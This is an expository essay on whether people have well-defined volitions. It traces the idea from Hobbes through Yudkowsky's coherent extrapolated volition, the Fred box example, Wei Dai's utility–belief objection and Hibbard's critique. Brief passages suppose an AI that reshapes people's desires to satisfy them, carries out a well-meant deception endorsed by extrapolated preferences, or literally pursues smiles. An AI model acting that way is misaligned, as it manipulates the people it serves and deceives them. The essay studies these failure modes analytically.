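# Whether people always have well-defined volitions, and how a volition is defined

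## What a volition is, and what it would take for everyone to have one

In some ethical theories and some designs for artificial intelligence (AI), a person's volition is what they want in the sense that should guide anyone helping them. It can differ from their decision, which is what they choose or ask for, because people sometimes base decisions on false beliefs. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for an AI that would benefit people, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) describes a mind that wants a wet sponge and sets the sponge on fire because it believes that fire makes sponges wet. A helper who followed the mind's volition rather than its decision would fetch water instead of handing over a match.

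Theories of this kind hold that helping a person means serving their volition, so they assume that people have fairly definite volitions. This assumption about people could be false of some people, or of everyone some of the time.

### The older sense: an act of will

For most of its history, "volition" has meant the act of willing that comes just before a voluntary movement. Thomas Hobbes (1651) gives a clear account of it in *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, the sixth chapter of *Leviathan*. When someone considers doing something, its good and bad consequences come to mind one after another, and the person feels drawn to it, then put off, then hopeful, then afraid. Hobbes calls this series of feelings deliberation, and it continues until the person either does the thing or thinks it impossible. He defines the will as the last appetite or aversion in the series, the one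 immediately before the action. A man who hesitates at the edge of a cold lake and then jumps has willed to jump, but if he walks away, his earlier urge to jump was only an inclination.

Hobbes contrasted this with the medieval universities' definition of the will as a "rational appetite". He argued that if that definition were right, nobody could voluntarily act against reason, and people plainly do. He also accepted that animals deliberate, and so have wills.

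In this older sense, everyone has volitions, because anyone who acts voluntarily had some last appetite before acting. But this is no use to a helper, because the last appetite matches the decision by definition, so the owner of the burning sponge counts as having willed to burn it.

Hobbes comes near the other sense in a remark about advice. He says that the appetites in deliberation depend on foreseeing a long chain of consequences, and hardly anyone sees to the end, so what people pursue is only an "apparent" good. Whoever sees furthest deliberates best and can give the best counsel to others. What a person chooses can therefore differ from what they would have chosen with more foresight. The newer sense of volition is meant to address that difference, but Hobbes never calls the better-informed choice the person's will.

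### Why an ethics might rest on volition

If things are good only in relation to someone's wants, the only standard a helper can use is the wants of the person they are helping. Hobbes accepted this premise, at least for people without a government or an agreed judge. He held that each man calls whatever he desires "good", and that no common rule for what is good can be found in the objects themselves.

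Yudkowsky reached a similar view in 2001 while thinking about an AI with nearly absolute physical power. He suggested that individual volition might be the only thing that matters in deciding what such an AI should do. Death would then be wrong only insofar as somebody does not want to die. Much of the appeal is that the designers don't have to settle hard questions, such as whether life is better than death, because they can leave them to each individual. On this view, nobody should interfere with a person who chooses life or, "in all probability", with one who chooses death.

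He named the resulting model volition-based Friendliness. It has a negative side, which is to avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration and to try to do something about them where they occur. Its positive side is to try to fulfil people's requests. (A request is a decision, so the positive side as worded would seem to hand over the match. A careful reading has to put the volition back in.)

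A year later, a reader on SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology, asked him why he had chosen this model. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: QUES: CFAI*, replied that he had previously worked with a more informal morality built on life, truth and joy. He then asked himself whether everyone has to value those three things, and decided that individuals may legitimately disagree about them unless there is an objective morality. On this view, if someone says "I want to die", that opinion overrides the value Yudkowsky sees in life. Freedom becomes the central good, and life, truth and joy become special cases of his own freedom to value them.

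In the same message he was already "leaning slightly away" from the pure version, toward an AI that respects freedom but also has its own conception of the good. He values life, truth, joy and freedom, and he chose to put freedom first. He thought an AI that reasons about morality for itself needs the process that led to that choice, not just the conclusion. But that process includes caring about the other three goods. He tentatively concluded that it may therefore be impossible to build a self-consistent AI that values only freedom. This concern is about building minds, and it leaves open whether people have volitions.

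### What happens when the volition is missing

The second question is more damaging for the pure version, in which right action consists entirely in serving volitions. If a person has no volition on some matter, the theory gives the helper no guidance. If the person has two, the helper has to pick one, and nothing in the theory makes either the better choice. And no action can serve a volition that contradicts itself. Under a mixed theory of the kind Yudkowsky was leaning toward, the helper could still judge in these cases that life is better than death or joy better than misery.

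The 2001 text contains a case of this sort from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. The citizens of Egan's society are software minds, and its deepest rules make intervention without consent impossible. A citizen who goes mad can spend thousands of years in confusion and pain, too damaged to authorise help or even to choose extinction. Yudkowsky quotes the passage, writes "defined how?" next to "consent", and wonders why the citizen did not foresee the madness and authorise help in advance. He treats the matter as "fine detail".

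The problem looks larger than that. The mad citizen may not currently want either to be helped or to be left alone. Egan's rule then leaves them to suffer, which somebody chose for reasons other than what the citizen wants. Authorising help in advance would solve the problem only if what the citizen wanted while sane still counts as what they want when mad.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought the trouble was much more ordinary. In the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) predicted that people would one day stop writing step-by-step programs and instead express their intentions to large programs that could understand them and do the rest. He saw several dangers in this. One is that the program could misread the wish, as happens in stories like *The Monkey's Paw*. Another is what he called self-deception. People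 are tempted to tell themselves that they know what they would like and just "can't quite express it clearly enough", as though the wish were already complete and only the wording were missing.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) quote a version of the passage in which Minsky faults this self-image for portraying a person as having "well-defined wishes, intentions, and goals" and adds that our goals themselves are ambiguous. He also imagined a genie offering three wishes, and suspected that a person would first ask to be told what they want most.

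If Minsky is right, a helper can't learn exactly what a person wants by listening better, because the person doesn't want anything exact. But he offers no experiment, only the observation that people are often ambivalent. An ambivalent person can still have a definite volition that is hard to find, much as someone can be unsure of a sum that has one answer. Muehlhauser and Helm cite laboratory evidence from Maurice Allais and from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for the claim that individual people have incoherent preferences. They conclude that a powerful machine told to satisfy human desires could not build a world that satisfies incoherent ones, and might meet its goal better by changing the desires. Even so, they end by recommending theories based on what people would want under ideal conditions, so they evidently think the incoherence may be resolvable.

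### Four tests

Maria's sister is booking a week's holiday for her as a surprise, and can choose the coast, the mountains or a city. Maria's volition has to meet four conditions before her sister can act on it.

Something about Maria must determine which place she wants. A tie is fine, since her sister can then book either and get it right. The test fails when nothing about Maria determines whether she prefers one of two places or wants them equally.

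There also has to be only one answer, however Maria's sister interprets her. This is hard to satisfy because, as Yudkowsky remarked in 2001, human beings have no single clear level for their ultimate goals. An observer could find those goals in a person's stated philosophy, in their emotions, or in what gives them pleasure and pain. If Maria's principles favour the mountains and her feelings favour the coast, her sister has to choose which level to use.

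The answer must also not contradict itself. Maria fails this condition if, within a single reading of her, she prefers the coast to the mountains and also the mountains to the coast. Less obvious contradictions can involve all three places, and spotting them takes a little formal apparatus.

Finally, a volition has to last. Hobbes doubted that appetites do, because a man's body is in "continual mutation" and the same things cannot always cause the same appetites in him. How long a volition must last depends on what the helper is doing. Maria's wants have to hold from the booking until she comes home if the helper is arranging a holiday, and much longer if the decision is about major surgery.

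These can fail separately. Maria might be perfectly consistent on Monday and just as consistent on Friday, in the opposite direction.

### Preference orderings and utility

Economists and decision theorists have exact versions of some of these conditions. They start from a preference ordering, which is a ranking of options. A ≻ B means that a person prefers A to B, and A ∼ B means that they find A and B equally good.

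An ordering is complete if, for every pair of options A and B, A ≻ B, A ∼ B or B ≻ A. If Maria prefers the coast to the mountains but cannot compare the city with either, her ordering is incomplete. According to an earlier edition of the entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most applications take completeness for granted, though in many everyday cases people neither have complete preferences nor need them. If the city is fully booked, for example, Maria's sister can still book the coast for her. If the mountains are fully booked, her sister has to choose between the coast and the city, and Maria's preferences don't settle which. So the mere existence of gaps is weak evidence against volition as a guide, because a gap matters only when somebody has to choose between the options it leaves unranked.

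An ordering is transitive if A ≻ B and B ≻ C together imply A ≻ C. Suppose Maria does rank the city, with coast ≻ mountains and mountains ≻ city. Transitivity then requires coast ≻ city. If she instead prefers the city to the coast, her preferences form a cycle, and whatever her sister books, Maria would rather have one of the others. She is also easy to exploit. If she has a ticket to the coast, she will pay £10 to swap it for the city, another £10 to swap the city for the mountains, and a third £10 to swap the mountains for the coast, which leaves her with her original ticket and £30 less.

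Theorists use gambles to measure how strong preferences are, which a ranking does not show. If Maria's ranking is the transitive one, we can score the coast 10 and the city 0. We then offer her a choice between the mountains for certain and a gamble that leads to the coast with probability *p* and to the city otherwise, and raise *p* until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent at 70%, the mountains score 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

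These scores are her utilities, and the expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A 60% chance of the coast is worth 6, so her sister should book the mountains. An 80% chance is worth 8, so she should take the gamble. The endpoints are arbitrary, so scores of 30, 24 and 10 would lead to the same choices.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such scores exist for anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions. The first two are completeness and transitivity. The third is that an indifference point like Maria's 70% always exists. The fourth is that mixing the same chance of another outcome into two gambles never reverses the preference between them.

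In this tradition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, preference is the basic concept and theorists construct the utility function to reflect it, so Maria's sister could not look the function up in Maria's head. The numbers summarise an ordering that must already be well-formed, so assigning them cannot repair a defective one. In 2001, Yudkowsky illustrated a simple choice with an action worth 23.75 and its omission worth 8.94, then said that the human mind uses no such exact figures, only rough feelings of how likely and how desirable things are.

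Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing*, drew the consequence for AI. Human beings do not maximise expected utility, so nobody can simply copy a person's utility function into a machine. In the original mathematics "wanting is deduced from deciding", and he therefore proposed to ask what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, which he considered the more general question. (To extrapolate people is to work out what they would want if they were changed in stated ways, for example by learning more.)

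The same approach works for one person. It makes the first test much easier to pass, because a decision process will usually produce an output even when no utility function fits it. Hobbes's man at the lake, for example, always ends up either in the water or out of it. But the output can still depend on which day the process runs or how the question is worded, so the other three tests are as hard to pass as before.

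Neither completeness nor transitivity requires Maria to keep the same ordering next week, and neither determines which of her orderings to serve. A definition of volition has to do that, and existing definitions fall into three families. The first defines her volition as the want behind her decision, or what she would choose if she had true beliefs. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) extends this idea to what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The second family defines her volition as the desire she endorses on reflection, as in Harry Frankfurt's "second-order volitions", which are wants about which of one's desires should move one to act. The third defines it as what an idealised Maria, fully informed and thinking clearly, would prefer, or would advise the actual Maria to want.

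## The two boxes: volition as the choice a person would make with true beliefs

Yudkowsky introduces the word "volition" in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes, A and B, and he asks a friend to hand him box A. The friend knows that the diamond is in box B. Fred decides on box A, but his volition is box B.

The friend could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, or hand him B. He could also destroy box A, secretly move the diamond from B to A, or let Fred have the empty box so that Fred chooses more carefully next time. Most of these get Fred the diamond, so knowing that he wants it narrows the options but doesn't settle which to choose. Fred may also want people to be honest with him, or want to learn from his own mistakes, and a full account of his volition would have to include those wants too.

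### Four explanations of the mistake

Yudkowsky gives four explanations of why handing over box A doesn't help Fred:

- Fred is disappointed when he opens box A, and would have been happier opening box B.
- If Fred gets A, he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B. If he gets B, he will be satisfied.
- Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond", and asked for A only because he guessed that it was that box.
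- If Fred had known which box contains the diamond, he would have chosen B.

All four explanations favour box B, so the example gives no reason to prefer any one of them. But each defines volition differently, and they give different results after a small change to the story. Suppose that box A contains a puppy. Fred wrongly thinks he dislikes dogs. He would love the puppy as soon as he opened the box, and it would make him much happier than the diamond. If he got the diamond instead, he would be pleased with it and never think about the other box again.

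If happiness is what counts, the friend should give Fred box A. Fred would be satisfied with either box, so avoiding regret doesn't favor either one. If what Fred wanted is what counts, he should get box B, because he wanted the box with the diamond. His informed choice depends on how much he learns. If he learns only where the diamond is, he picks B. If he also learns about the puppy, he still picks B, because he thinks he dislikes dogs. If he learns how happy the puppy would make him, he may well pick A.

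In the last explanation, Yudkowsky mentions only the "simple fact" of where the diamond is, which favours B. But it is hard to see why only that fact should count. A friend who knows that Fred will love the puppy knows something true and relevant that Fred doesn't, just as he does when he knows where the diamond is.

The happiness and regret tests have a different weakness, because a helper can satisfy both by changing Fred. If box A contained a drug that made him content with an empty box, he would be neither disappointed nor regretful. Yudkowsky built mainly on the informed choice Fred would have made before anything happened to him.

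### The 2003 formula

A year before the boxes, Yudkowsky (2003), in *Constructing volition*, had put the idea into a formula. Let *a* be an action, *x* an outcome, and U(*x*) the utility of that outcome to the person. P(*x*|*a*) is the probability that the person assigns to *x* if they do *a*. A consistent person decides on the action with the highest value of

Σ U(*x*) P(*x*|*a*)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Their volition is the action with the highest value of

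Σ U(*x*) F(*x*|*a*)

where F(*x*|*a*) is the "objective frequency" of *x* given *a*. The utilities are the same in both sums, and only the probabilities change. He offered this as a first approximation.

Suppose Fred values the diamond at 10 and an empty box at 0, and is 70% sure that the diamond is in box A. Exactly one box contains it, so he assigns a 30% probability to box B.

| | Box A | Box B |
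|---|---|---|
| With Fred's probabilities | 10 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 7 | 10 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 3 |
| With the true ones | 10 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 | 10 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 10 |

Fred's decision is therefore A and his volition is B. A person's decision can match their volition even when their beliefs are imperfect. If Fred had been only 30% sure of box A, he would still have been uncertain, but he would have asked for B and got what he wanted.

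The formula needs a utility function, and Yudkowsky conceded in the same message that humans don't strictly have one. He thought they have something looser, a system that combines how much they like things with how likely they think those things are. He was replying to Wei Dai, a member of the mailing list, who had objected that a person's choices aren't enough to separate what they want from what they believe.

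### Frequency and perfect information

Yudkowsky also put the formula into words, defining your volition as "the decision you would make if you had perfect information". For the two boxes, this gives the same result as using the objective frequency, but in other cases it doesn't.

Suppose a scratch card costs 1 and pays 100 if it wins, one card in 200 wins, and Fred cares only about the money. A card pays 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 on average, so buying one loses him an average of 0.5. If his volition is defined by these frequencies, it is not to buy. But the result is already under the coating, and a Fred with perfect information would buy the card if it were a winner, gaining 99, and leave it otherwise. The two versions of the definition therefore give opposite answers for one card in 200.

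*Decision Theory FAQ* makes a related distinction between right and rational decisions. A decision is right if its actual outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative, and rational if the person does what they have most reason to do at the time. When a Swedish army attacked a Russian one with no good reason to expect victory, and won, its decision was right but irrational. Fred would make the right decision about his card if he had perfect information, whereas knowing the frequencies would lead him to the decision that is rational for somebody who knows only the odds.

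A single card may not have an objective frequency. In a later essay, *Probability is in the Mind*, Yudkowsky discusses a coin that has landed but is still under someone's hand. On the Bayesian view, which he favours, the coin is already heads or tails, and a probability describes what somebody knows about it. If the same is true of the card, "1 in 200" describes the knowledge of someone who has seen only the odds.

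The formula could use the helper's knowledge instead. A friend who knows the odds would advise Fred against buying the card, and a friend who has seen under the coating would tell him to buy it. Both give sensible advice. But if each friend's advice defined Fred's volition, he would have two volitions at once, and the difference between them would have nothing to do with him.

Perfect information avoids this problem, but it may not exist. If Fred were buying a ticket for next week's draw, and the draw depended on a truly random quantum event, nothing about the present would determine whether his ticket wins. His volition about buying it would therefore be undetermined until the draw, when it is too late to buy. A sensible helper would use the best information available, as long as everyone understands that this estimates Fred's volition and doesn't define it.

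### What Fred would put in an AI's code

The formula corrects Fred's beliefs but doesn't change his utilities, so it is little use for questions that his present wants don't cover. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper gives the example of using Fred's volition to decide what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. In this version, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from the Islets of Langerhans (in reality, clusters of cells in the pancreas), where nobody has heard of AI.

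Besides being told a few facts, this Fred would have to learn whole disciplines and new skills, think about possible futures for humanity, answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. Even if this went well, he would need years before he could write the code. Yudkowsky adds that different "Everett branches" of Fred (versions of him in the parallel histories described by one interpretation of quantum mechanics) would probably write different AIs. Today's Fred might not recognise any of these versions of himself, since they would all have rejected many of the Islets' beliefs.

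So Fred's volition probably doesn't determine a single piece of code. But he clearly would not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is. A person can therefore have a definite volition about which AIs to avoid even if his volition about which to build is indefinite.

In the box example, people skip the extrapolation and just say that Fred wants box B. Answering the question about code requires an explicit procedure that takes in facts about Fred's mind and the world and produces an answer. Yudkowsky calls this procedure a "dynamic" and describes its inner workings only as "something complicated". He also points out that anyone can attach the label "volition" to anything. Someone could imagine Fred replaced with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves, and call the result Fred's volition.

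Fred would object to the potted plant, which suggests that he should have some say in how a helper extrapolates him. But the helper must already extrapolate him to find out what he would say about a hard case. Yudkowsky recognizes that this is circular, writing, "You cannot ask what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier." He avoids the problem by starting with changes that don't depend on the answer, such as more knowledge and faster thought. The helper asks this improved Fred what wisdom is, makes him wiser in that sense, and then asks him again.

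Yudkowsky accepts that different satisfactory starting definitions might lead to different stable results, each the best by its own standard. He is fairly relaxed about this so long as the outcome is a good world to live in. It matters more when asking whether Fred has exactly one volition, because two defensible procedures could give him two different volitions, and each resulting version of Fred would approve of the procedure that produced him.

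### The clauses of CEV, for one person

Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) for humankind as a whole, but most of its clauses describe changes to an individual.

The clause "knew more" covers Fred's choice between the boxes. "Thought faster" covers a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, they would predictably see and prefer a simpler method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends "thought faster" to include thinking better.

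A further clause covers what people would want if they "were more the people we wished we were". One example is Fred, who hates a man called Steve and wishes to be free of hatred. The clause can make a volition more or less definite. Someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. But someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be will carry that uncertainty into a great many other decisions.

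The extrapolated people must also have "grown up farther together". A procedure should not extrapolate Fred as though he had made all his decisions alone in a padded cell, because he will spend his life talking to other people. This is reasonable, but it means that Fred's volition depends on who he would have met and what they would have said to him, as well as on his own mind.

The next clauses limit CEV to cases where the extrapolation "converges rather than diverges" and where people's wishes agree. If the future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, Yudkowsky denies that the word "coherent" implies an extrapolated volition is necessarily coherent. He meant that an AI working from even one extrapolated human should act only on the coherent parts of that person's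 volition. Where several end points are possible, the AI should keep acceptable routes open and not choose between them.

Yudkowsky's last two clauses require the procedure to extrapolate and interpret people as they would wish. It must determine whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition before it determines what his volition is, and it may rewrite or replace itself if that is what people would want. Yudkowsky thought the order of these steps might affect the answer. If one order gave no coherent answer, he would accept trying another, but he was wary of searching through many procedures for one that did.

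### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how well an extrapolation has gone. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more principled.

Spread is unpredictability. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, or predictably not want one. Or there might be a 30% chance that you will want one, depending on things that are random at the quantum level, fixed but unknown, or too complicated to compute. Only the quantum case is clearly a gap in your volition. In the other two, there is a fact about what you will want, but the helper can't determine it. The distinction doesn't matter to a helper who has to go shopping tonight, but it matters a lot to whether people always have well-defined volitions, because a large spread might show only that people are hard to predict.

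Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if someone gave you one tomorrow, but would complain indignantly that you wanted one if nobody did. More information doesn't help, because the helper can already predict both reactions and can't satisfy either. Fred would also be muddled if he refused to consider that the diamond could be in box B, refused to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and was still indignant when he found box A empty.

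Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. Fred's actual decision is at "ground zero". At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation, as he would about box B. At medium distance, he would need a long education before the answer became obvious in retrospect. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible. A distant volition can still be definite, but the worry is that it may no longer have much to do with Fred, and that a helper who claims to follow it is very hard to check.

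All three measures apply to the output of one procedure, so they can't detect when two procedures produce different volitions for Fred that are each clear, consistent and easily explained.

Someone whose preferences are inconsistent in one area can also still have clear preferences elsewhere. A later account of CEV on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, a cycle like the one in Maria's holiday preferences. If the person is hungry and likes all three, any slice is still better than none. The cycle only makes it impossible to find the best topping.

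The same account recommends that an AI ignore the places where extrapolation gives incoherent answers. If the answers are incoherent everywhere, the designers have probably chosen a silly definition and should rethink it. This is reasonable engineering advice but a risky way to find out whether people have volitions, because someone who blames the definition every time will never conclude that people have no volitions, even if that is true. A note to the account contains a partial concession on this point: if a project needed a dozen attempts, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

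### When to stop extrapolating

Yudkowsky warns that in everyday life, people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because they are bad at this kind of prediction and have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, though Yudkowsky allows exceptions, such as between parents and children. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while Fred protested.

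Yudkowsky did not think the same rule would be safe for a genie. Suppose Fred makes a wish that would kill him, and the genie tries to explain the danger. Fred indignantly tells it to stop talking back and follow orders, and it does. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him. So Fred's refusal is final with a friend but not with something that has a genie's power. His volition is presumably the same in both cases, but the cases differ in how far it is safe to trust a helper's reading of it and how much damage a literal reading would do.

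Yudkowsky adds that when spread and muddle grow too high, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. He also wanted CEV to require much stronger evidence for doing something than for refraining from it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

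Yudkowsky needed these rules because he didn't assume that every volition is well defined. He wrote that, because of quantum uncertainty, "no definite answer may exist even in principle". He also accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, in which case the project should fail visibly and safely. His proposal didn't require each person's volition to be well defined. He thought some wishes of a whole population might be much more predictable than those of any one member, and that this could be enough for what he called emergency first aid.

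Someone helping one person can't use statistics in this way, and often can't wait either. If Fred's friend suspends judgement, Fred still gets box A, box B or nothing.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) rejects the assumption that human flourishing must extrapolate to a coherent end point, and aims at more immediate goals for a messy collection of people and systems. As a criticism of Yudkowsky, this is only partly right, since he hoped for coherence but did not take it for granted.

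*Position* (2026) raises a different objection, that CEV is "volitional all the way down". CEV always defines correctness by what people would want, so it depends on solving the entire extrapolation problem. *Position* instead proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, which holds whatever anyone's volition turns out to be. If idealised people would approve of a well-meant deception, an AI following CEV would carry it out, but the fixed minimum would forbid it. In Fred's case, a rule of honesty would presumably forbid secretly moving the diamond. The rule would also give a helper some guidance where a volition is missing, though it couldn't be used to work out which box Fred wants.

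### Hibbard's critique

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, criticized the theory soon after it appeared. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), he argues that the theory will probably fail because the extrapolation will not converge. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, where Yudkowsky worked.) He points out that a prediction is a probability distribution over possible futures, and there may be no single volition that fits all of them. He adds that because the laws of physics are not settled, convergence is hard to imagine however powerful the predictor is.

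This is a good argument against a complete volition, one that answers every question, but it is weaker against a partial one. The futures in a distribution can differ in many ways and still agree on particular points. Fred prefers the diamond to an empty box in practically all of his, whatever physicists discover. Yudkowsky had already said that the AI would extrapolate a range of possibilities and act only where they mostly agree. How much they would agree on is an open question, and neither man had evidence about it.

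Hibbard also thinks Yudkowsky has confused a theory of intelligence with a theory of friendliness. On his view, any intelligent system predicts the future to serve its values, so extrapolation isn't special to friendly ones. He is right that predicting well is part of intelligence, but a swindler can predict perfectly that Fred will regret taking box A and sell it to him anyway. A helper's prediction is useful to Fred because the helper acts on what Fred would want. Someone must first choose the conditions under which to ask what he would want, and that choice is not a prediction.

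Hibbard accuses Yudkowsky of inconsistency about how an AI would recognise a volition. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of training an AI to make humans smile, because it might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Elsewhere in the paper, he wrote that if people scream, the rules change. Hibbard asks how one system can recognise screams reliably when the other can't tell a human face from a drawing. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard repeats the point about an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to see the difference.

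The objection seems to misread the example. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, which is critical of Yudkowsky's side, quotes his definition of a technical failure, in which the AI faithfully executes code that doesn't do what its author thinks it does. An AI could therefore distinguish faces from drawings well and still make drawings, because the goal it acquired covers both. Hibbard does have a fair point that Yudkowsky never explains how to read a volition from a brain, and offers only "something complicated" instead of a method.

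Hibbard also objects that the theory assumes a "final" state of human history. Yudkowsky's paper does discuss "final dynamics", but it presents CEV as a first step for asking what people want next, and he doubted that humankind would use it forever. A stronger, related objection is that any extrapolation of Fred has to stop somewhere, and he may want one thing after a week of thought and another after fifty years of growing up. Yudkowsky suggests extrapolating far enough for medium-distance wishes to agree with one another, but that rule applies to a population and gives no stopping point for Fred alone.

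Hibbard himself proposes an AI that would recognise human happiness and unhappiness, combine them across people with heavy weight on the future, and learn what produces happiness in the long run. It would do this in continuing contact with people instead of calculating an answer in advance. One advantage is that Fred can be happy or unhappy even when his wants are muddled. But the proposal in effect chooses disappointment from the four explanations of Fred's mistake. If a drug would keep Fred happier for the rest of his life than the diamond would, an AI that went by happiness alone would give him the drug, even if he had asked for the diamond and knew which box it was in.

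## The ice cream question: whether wants can be separated from beliefs

The 2003 formula keeps a person's utilities and replaces their probabilities with the true ones, so applying it requires knowing which parts of the person's mind are wants and which are beliefs. An example from Yudkowsky shows why this can be hard. Someone sees two spinner wheels. Wheel A is one-tenth red and wheel B is nine-tenths red. They can have chocolate ice cream if A lands on red or vanilla if B does, and they choose A. Most people would guess that this person much prefers chocolate. But the person might prefer vanilla and believe, for some odd reason, that wheel B hardly ever lands on red. A helper should switch them to wheel B if they prefer vanilla, and leave their choice alone if they much prefer chocolate.

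### Wei Dai's objection

Yudkowsky made up the wheels in reply to an objection that Wei Dai sent to the SL4 list in September 2003. Dai pointed out that if a person has a utility function U and a probability function P, infinitely many other pairs, U′ and P′, rank all the options in the same order. Someone with one of those pairs would behave identically "in every possible situation". He concluded that there is no objective way to divide a person's preferences into values and beliefs, and therefore no objective way to work out what they would prefer if their beliefs were correct.

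His message doesn't include a proof, but there is a short one if the value of a prize can depend on the state of the world. Suppose tomorrow will be wet or dry. Nadia and Owen can each choose between a bet that pays £10 if it is wet and one that pays £1 if it is dry. Nadia thinks wet and dry are equally likely, and values a pound at 1 in any weather. Owen thinks wet is 80% likely. He spends most of his money outdoors, so he values a pound at 0.625 on a wet day and 2.5 on a dry one.

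| | £10 if wet | £1 if dry |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia, with her own beliefs | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Owen, with his own beliefs | 6.25 × 0.8 = 5 | 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Nadia, if the true chance of rain is 20% | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Owen, if the true chance of rain is 20% | 6.25 × 0.2 = 1.25 | 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 |

They both choose the wet-day bet, and they would agree about every other bet on the weather too. Owen's probability of rain is 1.6 times Nadia's, but she values wet-day money 1.6 times as much as he does. His probability of a dry day is 0.4 times hers, but he values dry-day money 2.5 times as much as she does. So probability times utility is the same for both of them in each kind of weather. But if the true chance of rain is 20%, Nadia's volition is the wet-day bet and Owen's is the dry-day bet. A helper who had watched every choice they ever made wouldn't know which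 bet to buy for whom.

The same method works for any probability of rain between 0 and 1 if the utilities change to compensate, so there are infinitely many such people. For these two bets, those who put the chance of rain below about 71% all have the wet-day bet as their volition, and those who put it higher all have the dry-day bet.

Giving Nadia and Owen the same evidence doesn't make their choices differ either. Suppose a forecaster predicts fine weather four times as often before dry days as before wet ones, and today she predicts fine weather. By the ordinary rules of probability, Nadia should lower her chance of rain to 20% and Owen should lower his to 50%. Nadia then values the wet-day bet at 2 and the other at 0.8, while Owen values them at 3.125 and 1.25, so both still choose the wet-day bet. They would choose differently only if Owen dropped his starting opinion and simply adopted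 20%.

However, the disagreement disappears if the helper knows what the weather will be. On a dry day, £1 is better than nothing for both of them, so both volitions are the dry-day bet. The proof is therefore a problem for a volition defined by objective frequencies, but not for one defined by perfect information. Fred's boxes seem so easy because his friend knows where the diamond is, whereas most helpers know only the odds. The friend should hand him box B even if Fred thought the diamond was probably there but would have valued it far more if it had come from box A.

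### Looking inside the head

Yudkowsky admitted in his reply that he hadn't looked into the result and might have got the mathematics wrong. He suggested that the infinitely many utility functions differed mostly in scale, which affects neither a person's choices nor their volition. But Owen's utilities are not just a rescaling of Nadia's, because the multiplier is different in wet and dry weather.

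He also thought that a person's probabilities can't take just any values. Ideally they obey the laws of probability, and in practice they follow looser psychological rules. For example, people sometimes judge that A and B together are more likely than A alone, and psychologists can predict when they will. But Owen's 80% and 20% obey the laws of probability as well as Nadia's figures do. Knowing how people form beliefs from evidence would help more. If Nadia and Owen have seen the same weather records, his 80% looks suspicious. But that knowledge would have to come from psychology, because we can't get it from their choices.

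Yudkowsky mainly answered that he never meant to rely on choices alone. He would "open up people's heads", find the system that produces their choices, and ask which parts of it behave like utilities and which like probabilities, expecting some overlap. In the person choosing an ice cream, he expected to find an estimate of each wheel's chances and an expected liking for each flavour. If the estimates are accurate and going without ice cream is worth 0, then 0.1 times the value of chocolate exceeds 0.9 times the value of vanilla, so the person must like chocolate more than nine times as much as vanilla.

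The proof is only about choices, so it doesn't refute this answer. *Realism and representations in decision theory* makes the supporting point that theories can agree about all of someone's preferences and still not be psychologically equivalent. If Nadia and Owen really have different estimates of rain in their heads, there is a fact about who has which estimate, even though nobody could discover it from their bets.

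A less drastic method is to ask them about bets that nobody could offer. Several sets of axioms for rational choice seem to give each person a unique probability function. *State-dependent utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2016) points out that this function is unique only relative to what we count as a constant outcome. If £1 counts as the same prize in any weather, Owen's choices imply a 50% chance of rain. If the constant prize is instead £1.60 on a wet day and 40p on a dry one, the same choices imply 80%. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler) also starts from probabilities that are not unique, then gives a reason from economic theory for selecting one. That might be a good reason for an economist to use the selected probabilities, but it doesn't show that they match what the person believes.

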